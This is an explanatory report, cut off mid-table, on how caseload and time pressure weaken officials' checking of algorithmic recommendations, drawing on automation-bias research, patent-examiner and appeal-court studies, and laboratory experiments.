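# Time pressure and workload in public-sector review of algorithmic outputs

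## How caseload limits the checking of an algorithm's output

Many public bodies use an algorithm to score, sort or summarise cases, or to propose a decision, and then have an official confirm or change the result before it takes effect. Lawmakers and agencies commonly present that official as the safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents on human oversight, from statutes to manuals for risk-assessment tools, and found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that such oversight achieves its aims. Lack of time is one reason it may not. An official who has two minutes for a file instead of twenty has less chance to read it and form a view, and so has to take more on trust.

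In Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a British government blog, Thea Snow describes Molly, a London social worker who takes calls from people worried about a child and decides which ones warrant investigation. One caller reports that a girl has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. A software tool rates the child as low risk, and Molly, despite her misgivings, takes no further action. If other callers were waiting, she would have even more reason to close the case, because that takes a minute, while enquiries would take far longer and delay everyone else.

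Molly is a *reviewer*, an official who must confirm, change or refuse an algorithm's output before it takes effect. The low rating is the *recommendation*, which here means any output given to a reviewer, including a summary or a draft. Her *caseload* is the number of cases she must handle in a given period, and her *review time is* the working minutes she can spend on one case. Managers may also set an *output target*, the number of cases they expect a reviewer to finish in a day, week or month, such as the daily targets for British visa officers. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. The *default outcome* is what happens to a case if the reviewer finds no reason to intervene in the time available.

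The default outcome determines who is harmed by a missed error. When a case closes unexamined, as Molly's did, the error harms a child whom nobody visits. If a recommendation to stop a benefit takes effect unexamined, the claimant loses the benefit and has to notice the mistake and contest it.

### Where the algorithm enters the work

How an official checks an output depends on what the algorithm produces. A sorting tool sends each case into a stream, such as simple or complex, before any official opens it. If the office allows less time for simple cases, officials have less chance to notice a complex case that was wrongly sorted as simple. A scoring tool gives each case a colour or a number. Green discusses the risk assessments that American judges see before they decide on release or sentence, and the predictions that child-services staff see before they choose which families to investigate.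 Other tools propose an action, such as granting or refusing an application, and the reviewer must decide whether the file supports it.

The worst mistake in a summary may be an omission, which a reviewer can find only by reading the original file, the work the office bought the tool to avoid. A draft decision comes with its reasons written, so a reviewer can sign it in seconds but has to write new reasons to disagree.

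Psychologists call Molly's deference *automation bias*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. Green cites London police officers who judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The concern began in aviation and medicine, but Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, now list public administration among the high-stakes fields where the bias occurs.

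*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, users follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway, as Molly did after hearing about the bruises. A heavy caseload is more directly relevant to the weak form, because an official with no time to open the file never sees the evidence against the recommendation.

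People also err in the opposite direction, so a human override is not necessarily a correction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is good. The Supporting Families post gives an example of aversion, in which Molly ignores the tool because she trusts her fifteen years of experience more than a computer, and one of plain misjudgement, in which she sends a low-risk call for assessment because she heard that morning about a child's death in a similar case.

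### Overloaded officials and their routines

Officials had too little time for their cases long before they used algorithms. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) is an early account of how they cope. Lipsky defined *street-level bureaucrats* as public employees who deal constantly with citizens, work with considerable independence and can affect people's lives extensively. He focused on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He examined conditions in which resources are short, authority is threatened and the public's expectations conflict. Resources included enough colleagues for the number of clients, and enough time and information for each official to decide.

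Lipsky argued that officials who lack adequate resources develop *simplifications*, mental categories that make their surroundings easier to manage, and *routines*, habitual ways of getting through the work. Judges in the lower courts of big cities processed tens of thousands of cases a year, under constant pressure from their superiors to reduce the backlog, and decided on bail and sentence without knowing the defendant's background. Even a conscientious judge has to use some shorter procedure, because there isn't time to give everyone a full hearing. Lipsky's later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, again described huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and inadequate resources as the normal conditions of this work.

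A risk colour or a proposed action is a simplification of the same kind, but the office supplies it, so the official no longer has to invent a rule of thumb for telling routine cases from difficult ones. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article by Spatola (2026), argues that relying on the machine becomes rational for the individual official when time is scarce and managers set productivity targets, because questioning an output takes more time and effort than it appears to be worth. Lipsky's definition rests on face-to-face contact, and many reviewers decide on paper without meeting the applicant. His argument about time still applies to them, because it requires only a queue of cases and some freedom in how to work through it.

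### A staffing example

A small calculation shows how caseload eats into checking. The figures are fictional and describe no real office.

Ten reviewers work 420 minutes each, which makes 4,200 minutes a day. They receive 600 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong. A full check takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of errors; a glance takes 1 minute and catches 20%. Every case gets one or the other. If *f* is the number of full checks, then

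20*f* + (600 − *f*) = 4,200,

so *f* is about 189, or 31.6% of the cases. The reviewers catch 60 × (0.316 × 0.8 + 0.684 × 0.2), or about 23, of the 60 errors. The table compares this with a lighter day and with a day on which a better algorithm makes half as many mistakes.

| Cases | Wrong recommendations | Minutes per case | Full checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
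| 300 | 30 | 14 | 205 | 18 | 12 | 61% |
| 600 | 60 | 7 | 189 | 23 | 37 | 39% |
| 600 | 30 | 7 | 189 | 12 | 18 | 39% |

When the caseload doubles and the algorithm stays the same, the reviewers catch 23 errors instead of 18. A manager who counts corrections would think that review had improved, even though roughly three times as many errors reached the public. The office would need 29 reviewers to check all 600 cases fully, and they would still miss 12 errors.

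The last row shows that a more accurate algorithm does not necessarily reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where undetected errors have serious consequences, notes that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. In the example, they increase even though the error rate halves as the caseload doubles. The total number of errors stays at 30, but reviewers miss 18 instead of 12 because they check a smaller share of the files. *Flow-by-Flow* refers to settings such as peer review, where anybody may submit and volume can keep compounding. This is less of a problem for a public body with a fixed population of clients.

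The calculation assumes that reviewers do nothing else all day, do not tire, and never overturn a correct recommendation. It also treats all errors as equally serious. Its most important assumption is that reviewers cannot tell in advance which recommendations are wrong, so full checks fall on right and wrong ones in proportion to their numbers. If reviewers could identify every wrong recommendation in advance, all 60 errors would get a full check and reviewers would catch 48. If misleading warning signs left every error among the files that got only a glance, they would catch 12.

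Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build a mathematical model in which reviewers do have some idea where to look. The reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and examines it properly only if π exceeds a threshold:

π* = θ / (κK).

Here *K* is the expected loss if an error escapes, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and θ is the cost of the reviewer's time. That cost rises with congestion, because each minute spent on one file delays all the files behind it. A longer queue therefore raises the threshold, and more drafts pass unread. Drafts above the threshold also get less attention, since the best review time is (1/κ) × log(π/π*), where π is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error and π* is the threshold. In one numerical illustration, high-risk drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises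 from about 11% to about 33%, so reviewers pass a draft without scrutiny even when they think it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

The reviewer in the model minimises total costs, so the result does not depend on laziness or cognitive bias. The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative rather than measured from officials. It may also overestimate how much officials check, because *K* can include harm to the person affected. A reviewer who answers to managers for unfinished cases but not for that harm would act on a smaller *K* and check less than the formula implies.

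Bartolucci and Vivo also assume diminishing returns, so that the first minutes of a check find the most errors. The staffing example allows only a glance or a full check, so it overstates the effect of caseload if a half-length check would still catch a useful share of errors. With a curve of their type drawn through the example's two points, a reviewer who spent seven minutes on each of 600 cases would catch about 69% of errors, compared with 79% for fourteen minutes on each of 300. A higher caseload still lowers the rate, but far less steeply than in the staffing example. Which version is more accurate probably depends on the file. Seven minutes may be enough to check whether a payslip matches a declared income, but nearly useless for a long interview transcript that makes sense only as a whole.

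Errors that reviewers miss can also come back as complaints, appeals and corrections, which lengthen the same queue. In another of the model's illustrations, AI assistance cuts the average staff time per task from 60 minutes to 51, including rework. Tasks still wait longer than under manual handling unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time, because an occasional task needs hours of repair and delays everything behind it.

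### Why the acceptance rate alone proves nothing

An office can easily measure its reviewers' *acceptance rate*, the share of the algorithm's recommendations that they leave unchanged. Measuring their *error-catching rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that they override, requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

Two offices can each accept 99% of 1,000 recommendations but catch very different shares of the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose the algorithm made ten mistakes in the first office, where reviewers read every file and corrected all ten. Their error-catching rate is 100%. In the second office, the algorithm made a hundred mistakes, and reviewers read nothing and changed ten recommendations at random. On average, this corrects one mistake, a rate of 1%, and spoils nine sound results. Acceptance rates this high do occur in practice. Staff in Polish job centres changed almost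 none of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people.

The staffing example shows the same thing less starkly. Its reviewers accept 94% of recommendations on the light day and 96% on the heavy day. The acceptance rate rises by only two percentage points, even though the share of errors they catch falls from 61% to 39%.

For a yes-or-no decision, the remedy is to count overrides of right and wrong recommendations separately. The numbers below are from the heavy day.

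| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Sound result stands: 540 | Reviewer introduces an error: 0 |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Error takes effect: 37 | Reviewer corrects the error: 23 |

The zero depends on the assumption that reviewers never replace a sound recommendation with a worse decision, which real offices cannot rely on. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. The evidence he cites also shows that judges often decide more harshly for Black defendants than for white ones with the same risk score. A high override rate in such a court would be poor evidence that judges were checking the recommendations carefully.

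To fill in the table, an office needs an independent standard of correctness. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, with ample time and without seeing the recommendation. Successful appeals are a weaker substitute because they reveal mistakes only in cases that were appealed.

Even a complete table does not show whether the recommendation influenced anyone. A reviewer who would have refused an application anyway agrees with a recommendation to refuse without relying on it. Many experiments therefore ask participants for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human reliance on AI, 20 of which used this two-step procedure at least in part. They point out that neither the rate of agreement nor the rate of switching to the machine's answer shows whether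 the reliance was appropriate.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that do bear on it, all from cases in which either the person or the machine, but not both, was right at the start. A person who was right and meets wrong advice either keeps the decision (correct self-reliance) or abandons it (over-reliance). A person who was wrong and meets right advice either switches (correct AI reliance) or refuses to (incorrect self-reliance). Researchers turn these counts into two ratios, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives equivalent formulas:

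- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)
- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

A public body could calculate these measures only if officials recorded a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, which would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Scores and summaries need other measures. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves their estimate towards the machine's. With a summary, officials may not visibly accept anything that could be counted.

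### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments about rushed reviewers tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that less time changes officials' decisions, that officials follow algorithms, and that less time makes officials follow algorithms more.

Researchers can test whether less time changes decisions without studying an algorithm, by comparing officials who have different amounts of time for otherwise similar cases. If their decisions differ, time matters. Showing that the hurried decisions are worse requires a separate test of quality, because haste might simply lead officials to grant or refuse more often.

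Evidence that officials follow algorithms comes from experiments that compare how people respond to correct and incorrect recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but it remained large. The experiment was not designed to vary the time per image, so it cannot show what a heavier caseload would have done. The participants were also not civil servants, which is a general problem with this research. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices.

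To show that less time makes people follow algorithms more, a study has to vary both the time and the advice. Suppose, in another fictional case, that officials without a recommendation decide 80% of cases correctly with twenty minutes per case and 60% with five. When they see a wrong recommendation, they decide 60% correctly with twenty minutes and 40% with five. Having less time lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points with or without the recommendation, and the wrong recommendation lowers it by 20 points at both speeds. Time pressure therefore makes the officials less accurate but does not increase the recommendation's influence on them. If they decided only 20% correctly with five minutes and a wrong recommendation, the recommendation would lower accuracy by 40 points, twice its effect at twenty minutes.

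Several works report that pressure strengthens automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies indicating that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* relays a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default. *Computer Says No* (2021) adds that a lighter mental load and feeling accountable for the decision both reduce the bias. Spatola says directly that pressure has this effect in offices, but the experiments he describes from his own work deal more with the form of the assistance and repeated exposure to it than with the number of cases per day.

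In one experiment, by contrast, complexity and interruptions did not make people over-rely more on a computer system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine simulated patients with correct computer alerts, incorrect ones or none, while varying the complexity of the task and interrupting some of the work. Incorrect support increased missed prescribing errors by 33.3% in simple scenarios, 24.5% in simple scenarios with interruptions and 26.7% in complex ones, so the students plainly over-relied on the system in all three conditions. Complexity and interruptions are different from a shortage of time, so the result does not refute the claim about time, but it does make it unsafe to assume that every kind of pressure at work increases deference to a machine.

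## Patent examiners and appeal judges: what less time does to decisions

The best evidence that review time changes officials' decisions comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them, so researchers can compare the same person's decisions with more time and with less. A similar study looks at federal appeal courts, where judges review other judges' rulings. None of this research involves reviewing an algorithm's recommendations, so it cannot show whether having less time makes officials more likely to follow them.

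### Hours, credits and the presumption of validity

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited period. To decide whether to grant one, an examiner searches the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents and other publications, and compares it with what the applicant claims to have invented. Applicants must disclose relevant documents they know about but have no duty to look for others, so the examiner's own search matters.

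Rejecting a patent claim as obvious generally takes longer than rejecting it for lack of novelty. To show lack of novelty, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers the whole claim. To show obviousness, the examiner usually has to find several documents that each cover part of it and explain why a person skilled in the field would have combined them.

The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements when it arrives. An examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent, however doubtful the invention seems. Granting is therefore the default, even when the examiner has run out of time to find the document that would justify rejection.

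The patent office sets the hours allotted per application according to the technology and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, where GS-7 is a junior grade and GS-14 a senior one. Each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Those hours have to cover reading it, searching for prior art, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. The allotments changed little from 1976 until 2010, when the office added two hours to each.

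The allotted hours work as an output target in practice, because examiners earn credits for the work they complete and managers rate them against a production goal. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, a GS-7 examiner is expected to complete about four applications in 80 hours of examining, and a GS-14 examiner about eight. It makes sense to expect more of experienced examiners because they should work faster, but they may not become fast enough to do the same job in half the time.

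### The same examiners before and after promotion

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. The figures here come from their 2014 working paper of the same title. They matched the records of 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onwards and with a final outcome by July 2012, to staff lists obtained through freedom of information requests. The lists gave the grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications within a small technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners should not receive systematically better inventions than junior ones.

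Their statistical model splits the chance that an examiner grants an application into parts:

chance of a grant = examiner's own baseline + effect of the year + effect of the pay grade + effect of experience + other variation.

The individual baseline matters because generous examiners might stay longer or get promoted more often. In a simple comparison of senior and junior staff, that difference in temperament would look like an effect of having less time. With a baseline for each person, the pay-grade effect reflects only how examiners changed as they were promoted.

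The table shows the allotted hours and the estimated change in the grant rate. The grant rate averaged 68% across the sample. The estimates in the last column also account for years of experience.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
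| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Grant rates rise with each step up in grade, as examiners' allotted hours fall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate a total increase of 9 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on the model. The lowest estimate comes from a small group of examiners whom they could follow from GS-7 through GS-14.

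Promoted examiners also seemed to do less of the time-consuming work. Obviousness made up 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 4.4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Among granted patents, the share of cited documents found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points, from an average of 55%. The paper acknowledges that this is a crude measure of searching, because it leaves out rejected applications and counts documents instead of hours. Both changes are modest, but they are in the direction we would expect if examiners were short of time.

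### Were the extra patents weaker?

Junior examiners might reject good applications out of inexperience or caution, in which case the later grants would be corrections. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, so they needed separate evidence on the quality of the extra patents.

Patent owners must pay fees at intervals to keep their patents in force, and they tend to abandon those that are not worth the money. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were about 22 percentage points less likely to survive the first renewal, at around four years, than patents the same examiners had granted at GS-7. At eight years the gap was about 42 points.

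The additional grants alone cannot explain the size of the eight-year figure. According to the paper's estimates, the grant rate would be about 54% if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7. A 19-point increase would raise it to 73%, so the additional patents would make up about a quarter of those granted at GS-14. Even if owners renewed none of them, the average renewal rate could fall by no more than about 26 points. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the mix of inventions. In any case, renewal measures commercial value, and a valid patent may protect a product that nobody buys.

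The evidence from citations by later patents is less consistent. Citations rose between GS-7 and GS-11, then declined to near their starting level. Frakes and Wasserman give more weight to the decline because it is hardest at the junior grades to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

A comparison with other patent offices addresses validity more directly. Many American applicants seek protection for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the legal standards are similar and the offices spend substantially more resources on each application. In *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), a policy proposal, Frakes and Wasserman report that patents American examiners granted after promotion were less likely to succeed at those two offices. This is better evidence that the additional grants included mistakes, although it covers only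 inventions that applicants also tried to patent in Europe and Japan.

The proposal also estimates that the office would issue about 40,000 fewer patents a year if all examiners had the same hours as a GS-7. The 2014 working paper put the number at 60,000 to 80,000. Both figures depend on the assumption that senior examiners would use extra hours much as junior ones do. The policy would either require a larger budget or lengthen the queue.

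### Lost time, experience and supervision

Promotion changes more than an examiner's time allotment, and examiners also gain experience as they move up. For any one examiner, experience is hard to separate from calendar time, because each passing year adds a year of service. To deal with this, Frakes and Wasserman grouped experience into two-year blocks, which let them compare examiners who had served equally long but were promoted at different speeds.

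Examiners' grant rates jumped on promotion, then eventually drifted down until the next one. If examiners simply became more lenient with age, the rates should have climbed steadily. At GS-14, where examiners spend four and a half years on average, the grant rate was about 2 percentage points below its starting level by the fifth or sixth year and about 7 points below it after the ninth. One plausible explanation is that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, and each promotion then takes away some of the time they need to write them.

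This pattern counts against the idea that higher pay makes examiners complacent. Examiners receive pay rises even within a grade, so their grants should have risen between promotions too. The pattern also counts against the idea that examiners grant more in order to get promoted, unless that motive grows stronger after each promotion.

The method works less well for junior staff. Only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so length of service varies little within that grade. Once the model allows for experience, the rise at GS-9 is too small to distinguish from chance. Large companies and other large organisations also filed a somewhat higher share of the cases that examiners handled after leaving GS-7, which suggests that assignment was not perfectly random in the lowest grades. That share hardly changed from GS-12 upwards.

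Supervision is a more serious problem because the last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, first for some decisions and then for all. Those two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points that remain after allowing for experience. Examiners might then grant more because their decisions are checked less, rather than because they have less time.

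Frakes and Wasserman point out that grants had already risen with earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision. They concede that supervisors might relax informally as examiners move up, but it is then unclear why obviousness rejections, which take the most time, should fall more consistently than other kinds. Supervisors would also have to relax abruptly at each promotion and then become stricter again over the following years. These arguments make lost time the likelier cause of much of the increase, but they do not show how much of the rise at the last two steps is due to time rather than supervision.

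### Two more hours, and what they might be worth

Later work on drug patents tests the effect of time without relying on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, used the patent office's February 2010 decision to give every examiner two more hours per application. The decision did not change any examiner's grade, pay or signing authority. If too little time had been causing mistakes, patents granted after the reform should have been sounder.

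The study focused on *secondary patents*, which protect features such as a drug's dosage or the way a patient takes it, rather than its active ingredient. Companies often file them years after the original patent, so these patents can delay cheaper generic versions. They also require a more difficult search, because an examiner can look up an active ingredient by its chemical structure but can't as easily establish that nobody had thought of giving a known drug as a capsule.

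The study tested the validity of American patents by checking whether the European Patent Office had allowed the same applications. For secondary patents, the rate of European agreement rose after the 2010 reform but fell by roughly 10 percentage points soon after a promotion that cut an examiner's hours, while the examiner's grant rate went up. For active-ingredient patents, promotion made no detectable difference. The effect was also stronger where the American examiner probably could not see a European search report, and so had less help finding earlier documents.

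The contrast between the two kinds of patent matters because a newly promoted examiner has the same salary and supervisor for both. If promotion simply made people careless, active-ingredient patents should have suffered too. The 2010 reform reached every examiner at once, so anything else that changed that year could have contributed to the results. But the 2010 evidence does not share the main weakness of the promotion studies, and both methods lead to the same conclusion.

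Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's reviews of secondary drug patents would save more in later litigation alone than it would cost the patent office. They were testing the legal scholar Mark Lemley's 2001 argument that patents are so rarely litigated that it may be cheaper to let courts deal with the few bad patents that matter.

Patients and insurers would also gain, because generic drugs would arrive sooner, by an estimated total of 16.9 years across all the approved drugs affected. The authors estimate that the benefit to buyers of existing drugs would far exceed the cost of the additional examination. They are more cautious about the overall balance, because companies that expect a shorter monopoly may develop fewer new drugs, and that loss is difficult to estimate. The loss also has little to do with whether examiners apply the law correctly,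 since a patent system could reward drug development by lengthening the terms of valid patents rather than by granting invalid secondary ones.

### A flood of immigration appeals

Appeal judges are more like the reviewers in this report than patent examiners are, because they start with someone else's decision and have to accept or change it. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) asked whether federal appeal courts overturned fewer decisions when their caseload suddenly grew.

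In early 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice, extended a faster procedure to most of its work, allowing a single member to uphold a deportation order without giving reasons. Thousands more people took their cases to the federal appeal courts, mostly to the Second Circuit, based in New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The number of new cases in each rose by more than 40%, while the increases in other circuits were much smaller.

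Huang looked at civil appeals from the ordinary trial courts, such as disputes over contracts, employment or copyright. The immigration cases went straight from the Board to the appeal courts, so they could affect civil appeals only by taking up the appeal courts' time. He did not measure outcomes in the immigration appeals themselves, because a change there might only have reflected a change in the quality of the appeals. He also left out criminal and prisoner cases, because new laws and Supreme Court rulings were changing those in the same period.

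He then compared the Second and Ninth Circuits with nine others, from late 1997 to late 2005. He counted as a reversal any decision that overturned at least part of the trial court's ruling or sent the case back. Before the surge, about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth ended in reversal. Three years into the surge, the rate had fallen by about 4 percentage points in each, while rates in the other circuits stayed roughly level.

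The decline remained when Huang excluded appeals by people without lawyers, which the courts handle differently. It also remained when he excluded cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers might have been busy with immigration work. The number of civil appeals did not change suddenly, so a rush of weak cases is an unlikely explanation.

Reversals also fell during an earlier shortage of judges, as vacancies on the Second Circuit grew to five of its thirteen seats between 1996 and 1998 while the Senate delayed new appointments. They recovered when four new judges arrived in 1998. Politics cannot easily explain both changes. Most of the departing judges were Republican appointees and a Democratic president chose the new ones, so the court shifted toward Democratic appointees both times.

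Only two courts received the surge in cases, which is a small basis for a general estimate, and Huang warns against assuming that the same increase would have the same effect elsewhere. He also had no data on individual judges or on how the courts prepared cases, so the effect may have come from judges reading less or from staff filtering more. Huang quotes possible explanations from two judges. Judge Ruggero Aldisert worried that courts would uphold some rulings because a reversal requires "a time-consuming, researched opinion". Judge Patricia Wald thought that pressure led courts to dispose of too many appeals on the ground that a party had failed to raise a point properly at an earlier stage.

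Huang also could not say whether the additional affirmances were mistakes, and he considers the possibility that they were sensible. An appeal court's main advantage over the trial judge is time to reflect, so a court without that time may introduce errors if it keeps overturning rulings as often as before. This is a fair argument for deferring to a trial judge who has heard the witnesses and considered the arguments. It would apply to software only if the software were more reliable than a hurried official on the cases where they disagree, which an office would have to test.

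### The answer that needs the least justification

Lack of time led patent examiners to grant patents more often and appeal judges to reverse trial decisions less often. Both groups moved towards the decision that took less work to justify. An examiner has to explain a rejection but can grant a patent by not finding a reason to reject it. An appeal court that reverses a decision has to show what the trial judge got wrong.

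When patent examiners are rushed, applicants benefit, but competitors and customers are harmed, and they have no part in the decision and may never learn of it. Rushed appeal judges harm the person who brought the appeal. The question of who is harmed by haste also arises for asylum staff with output targets and benefit staff who earn credits for finished cases, because one decision may take much longer to write than the other.

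Changing the default would not make hurried officials more accurate, but it would change which mistakes they make. In a fictional example, 100 of an office's 1,000 cases call for the answer that needs written reasons, and staff identify 80 of them with ample time but only 50 when rushed. If the default is to grant, rushing means that 30 more people receive something they are not entitled to. If the default is to refuse, a similar failure deprives 30 more people of something they should have had. An office should therefore choose its default according to which mistake does more damage and is harder to put right.

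The work that follows a decision, like the work of writing it, can favor granting a patent. A rejected applicant can file again, while a grant ends the matter. About 40% of the applications that the American office received in the 2016 fiscal year were repeat filings, compared with 11% in 1980. Frakes and Wasserman found that as the office's backlog began to grow in the mid-1990s, grant rates rose more in technologies where applicants often file again than in those where they seldom do. Grants in the former would save the most future work. This was a response to the queue as a whole, and it could occur even if every examiner had enough time for each application.

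Software that drafts the reasons for a refusal can make refusing easier than granting, even where granting is still the official default. A hurried official would then probably sign the draft. This is a reasonable prediction from the studies of examiners and judges, though neither tested it.

### Higher targets and AI search

The hours in the table above are historical. The USPTO told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that, from October 2019, it gave all examiners more time for applications with features such as many claims or a long description. Examiners with the smallest time allotments also received more time, and the office planned further increases for October 2020.

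Output requirements have since risen. According to the patent lawyers Datta and Shinbashi (2026), examiners have had to meet 100% of their production goal since 1 October 2025, up from 95%, which means about 5% more output in the same working hours. Fox Rothschild's *USPTO Implements Change to Restrict Examiner Interviews* adds that examiners now need higher production to earn the maximum pay. Some examiners quoted in Robertson's *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (2025) expect quality to slip. They have an interest in lower targets, but their prediction agrees with what happened when promotions cut examiners' hours.

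The new rules also limit the credit examiners get for interviewing applicants. Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog that relied on conversations with examiners, reported a cap of one hour per case. Many lawyers concluded that second interviews had become almost impossible. Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026) reports that the office disputed this at a webinar in July 2026, saying second interviews remained available. They need a supervisor's approval, according to Datta and Shinbashi.

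Examiners now have AI search tools, including Similarity Search, which looks for earlier documents that resemble an application. Such a tool could save hours of searching, but it could also lead to omission errors. If the decisive document is missing from the results and the examiner has no time to look elsewhere, the patent is granted because of the presumption of validity.

Examiners already had such tools when the higher production standard took effect, but the timing alone does not show that the office raised the standard because of the tools. Frakes and Wasserman's promotion data end in 2012, too early to show whether faster searching makes up for the higher target. The 2026 rules also give examiners less credit for cases on the Patent Prosecution Highway, a scheme for applications whose claims another country's patent office has already found acceptable. This is a warning that an office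 may allow less time for review when somebody else has done part of the work. The lower credit may fairly reflect the work saved, but it also leaves examiners less time to discover that the other office was wrong.

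## Laboratory experiments on time pressure and machine advice

The studies of patent examiners and appeal judges involved no algorithm. Laboratory experiments can fill that gap because researchers can vary both the time available and the advice given. The few experiments that have varied both have produced conflicting results. In some, hurried people follow wrong advice more often, while in others they use advice less overall. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the advice appears before or after people have formed their own answer.

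### Advice before or after a first answer

In 2022 the psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 9 seconds or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and others had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in one experiment and after it in the other.

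When the advice came first, time pressure made performance worse with or without an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed only the people working alone, so the later advice seems to have made up for a rushed inspection. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself, which suggests that they rejected a lot of correct advice. These results measure overall performance, so they don't separate the benefit of following correct advice from the harm of following wrong advice.

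Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured reliance on wrong advice separately. Their participants, recruited online in the United States, played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules, and participants had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The advice named a medicine and gave a one-line reason. The suggested medicine was the best one 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Choosing the less effective medicine earned half a point, so someone who always copied the advice would score about 70%. The researchers set these rates themselves, so the results do not depend on the quality of a particular AI model.

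To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, although participants could continue. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. The table leaves out a group that received a random mixture of the three arrangements. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants copied.

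| | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

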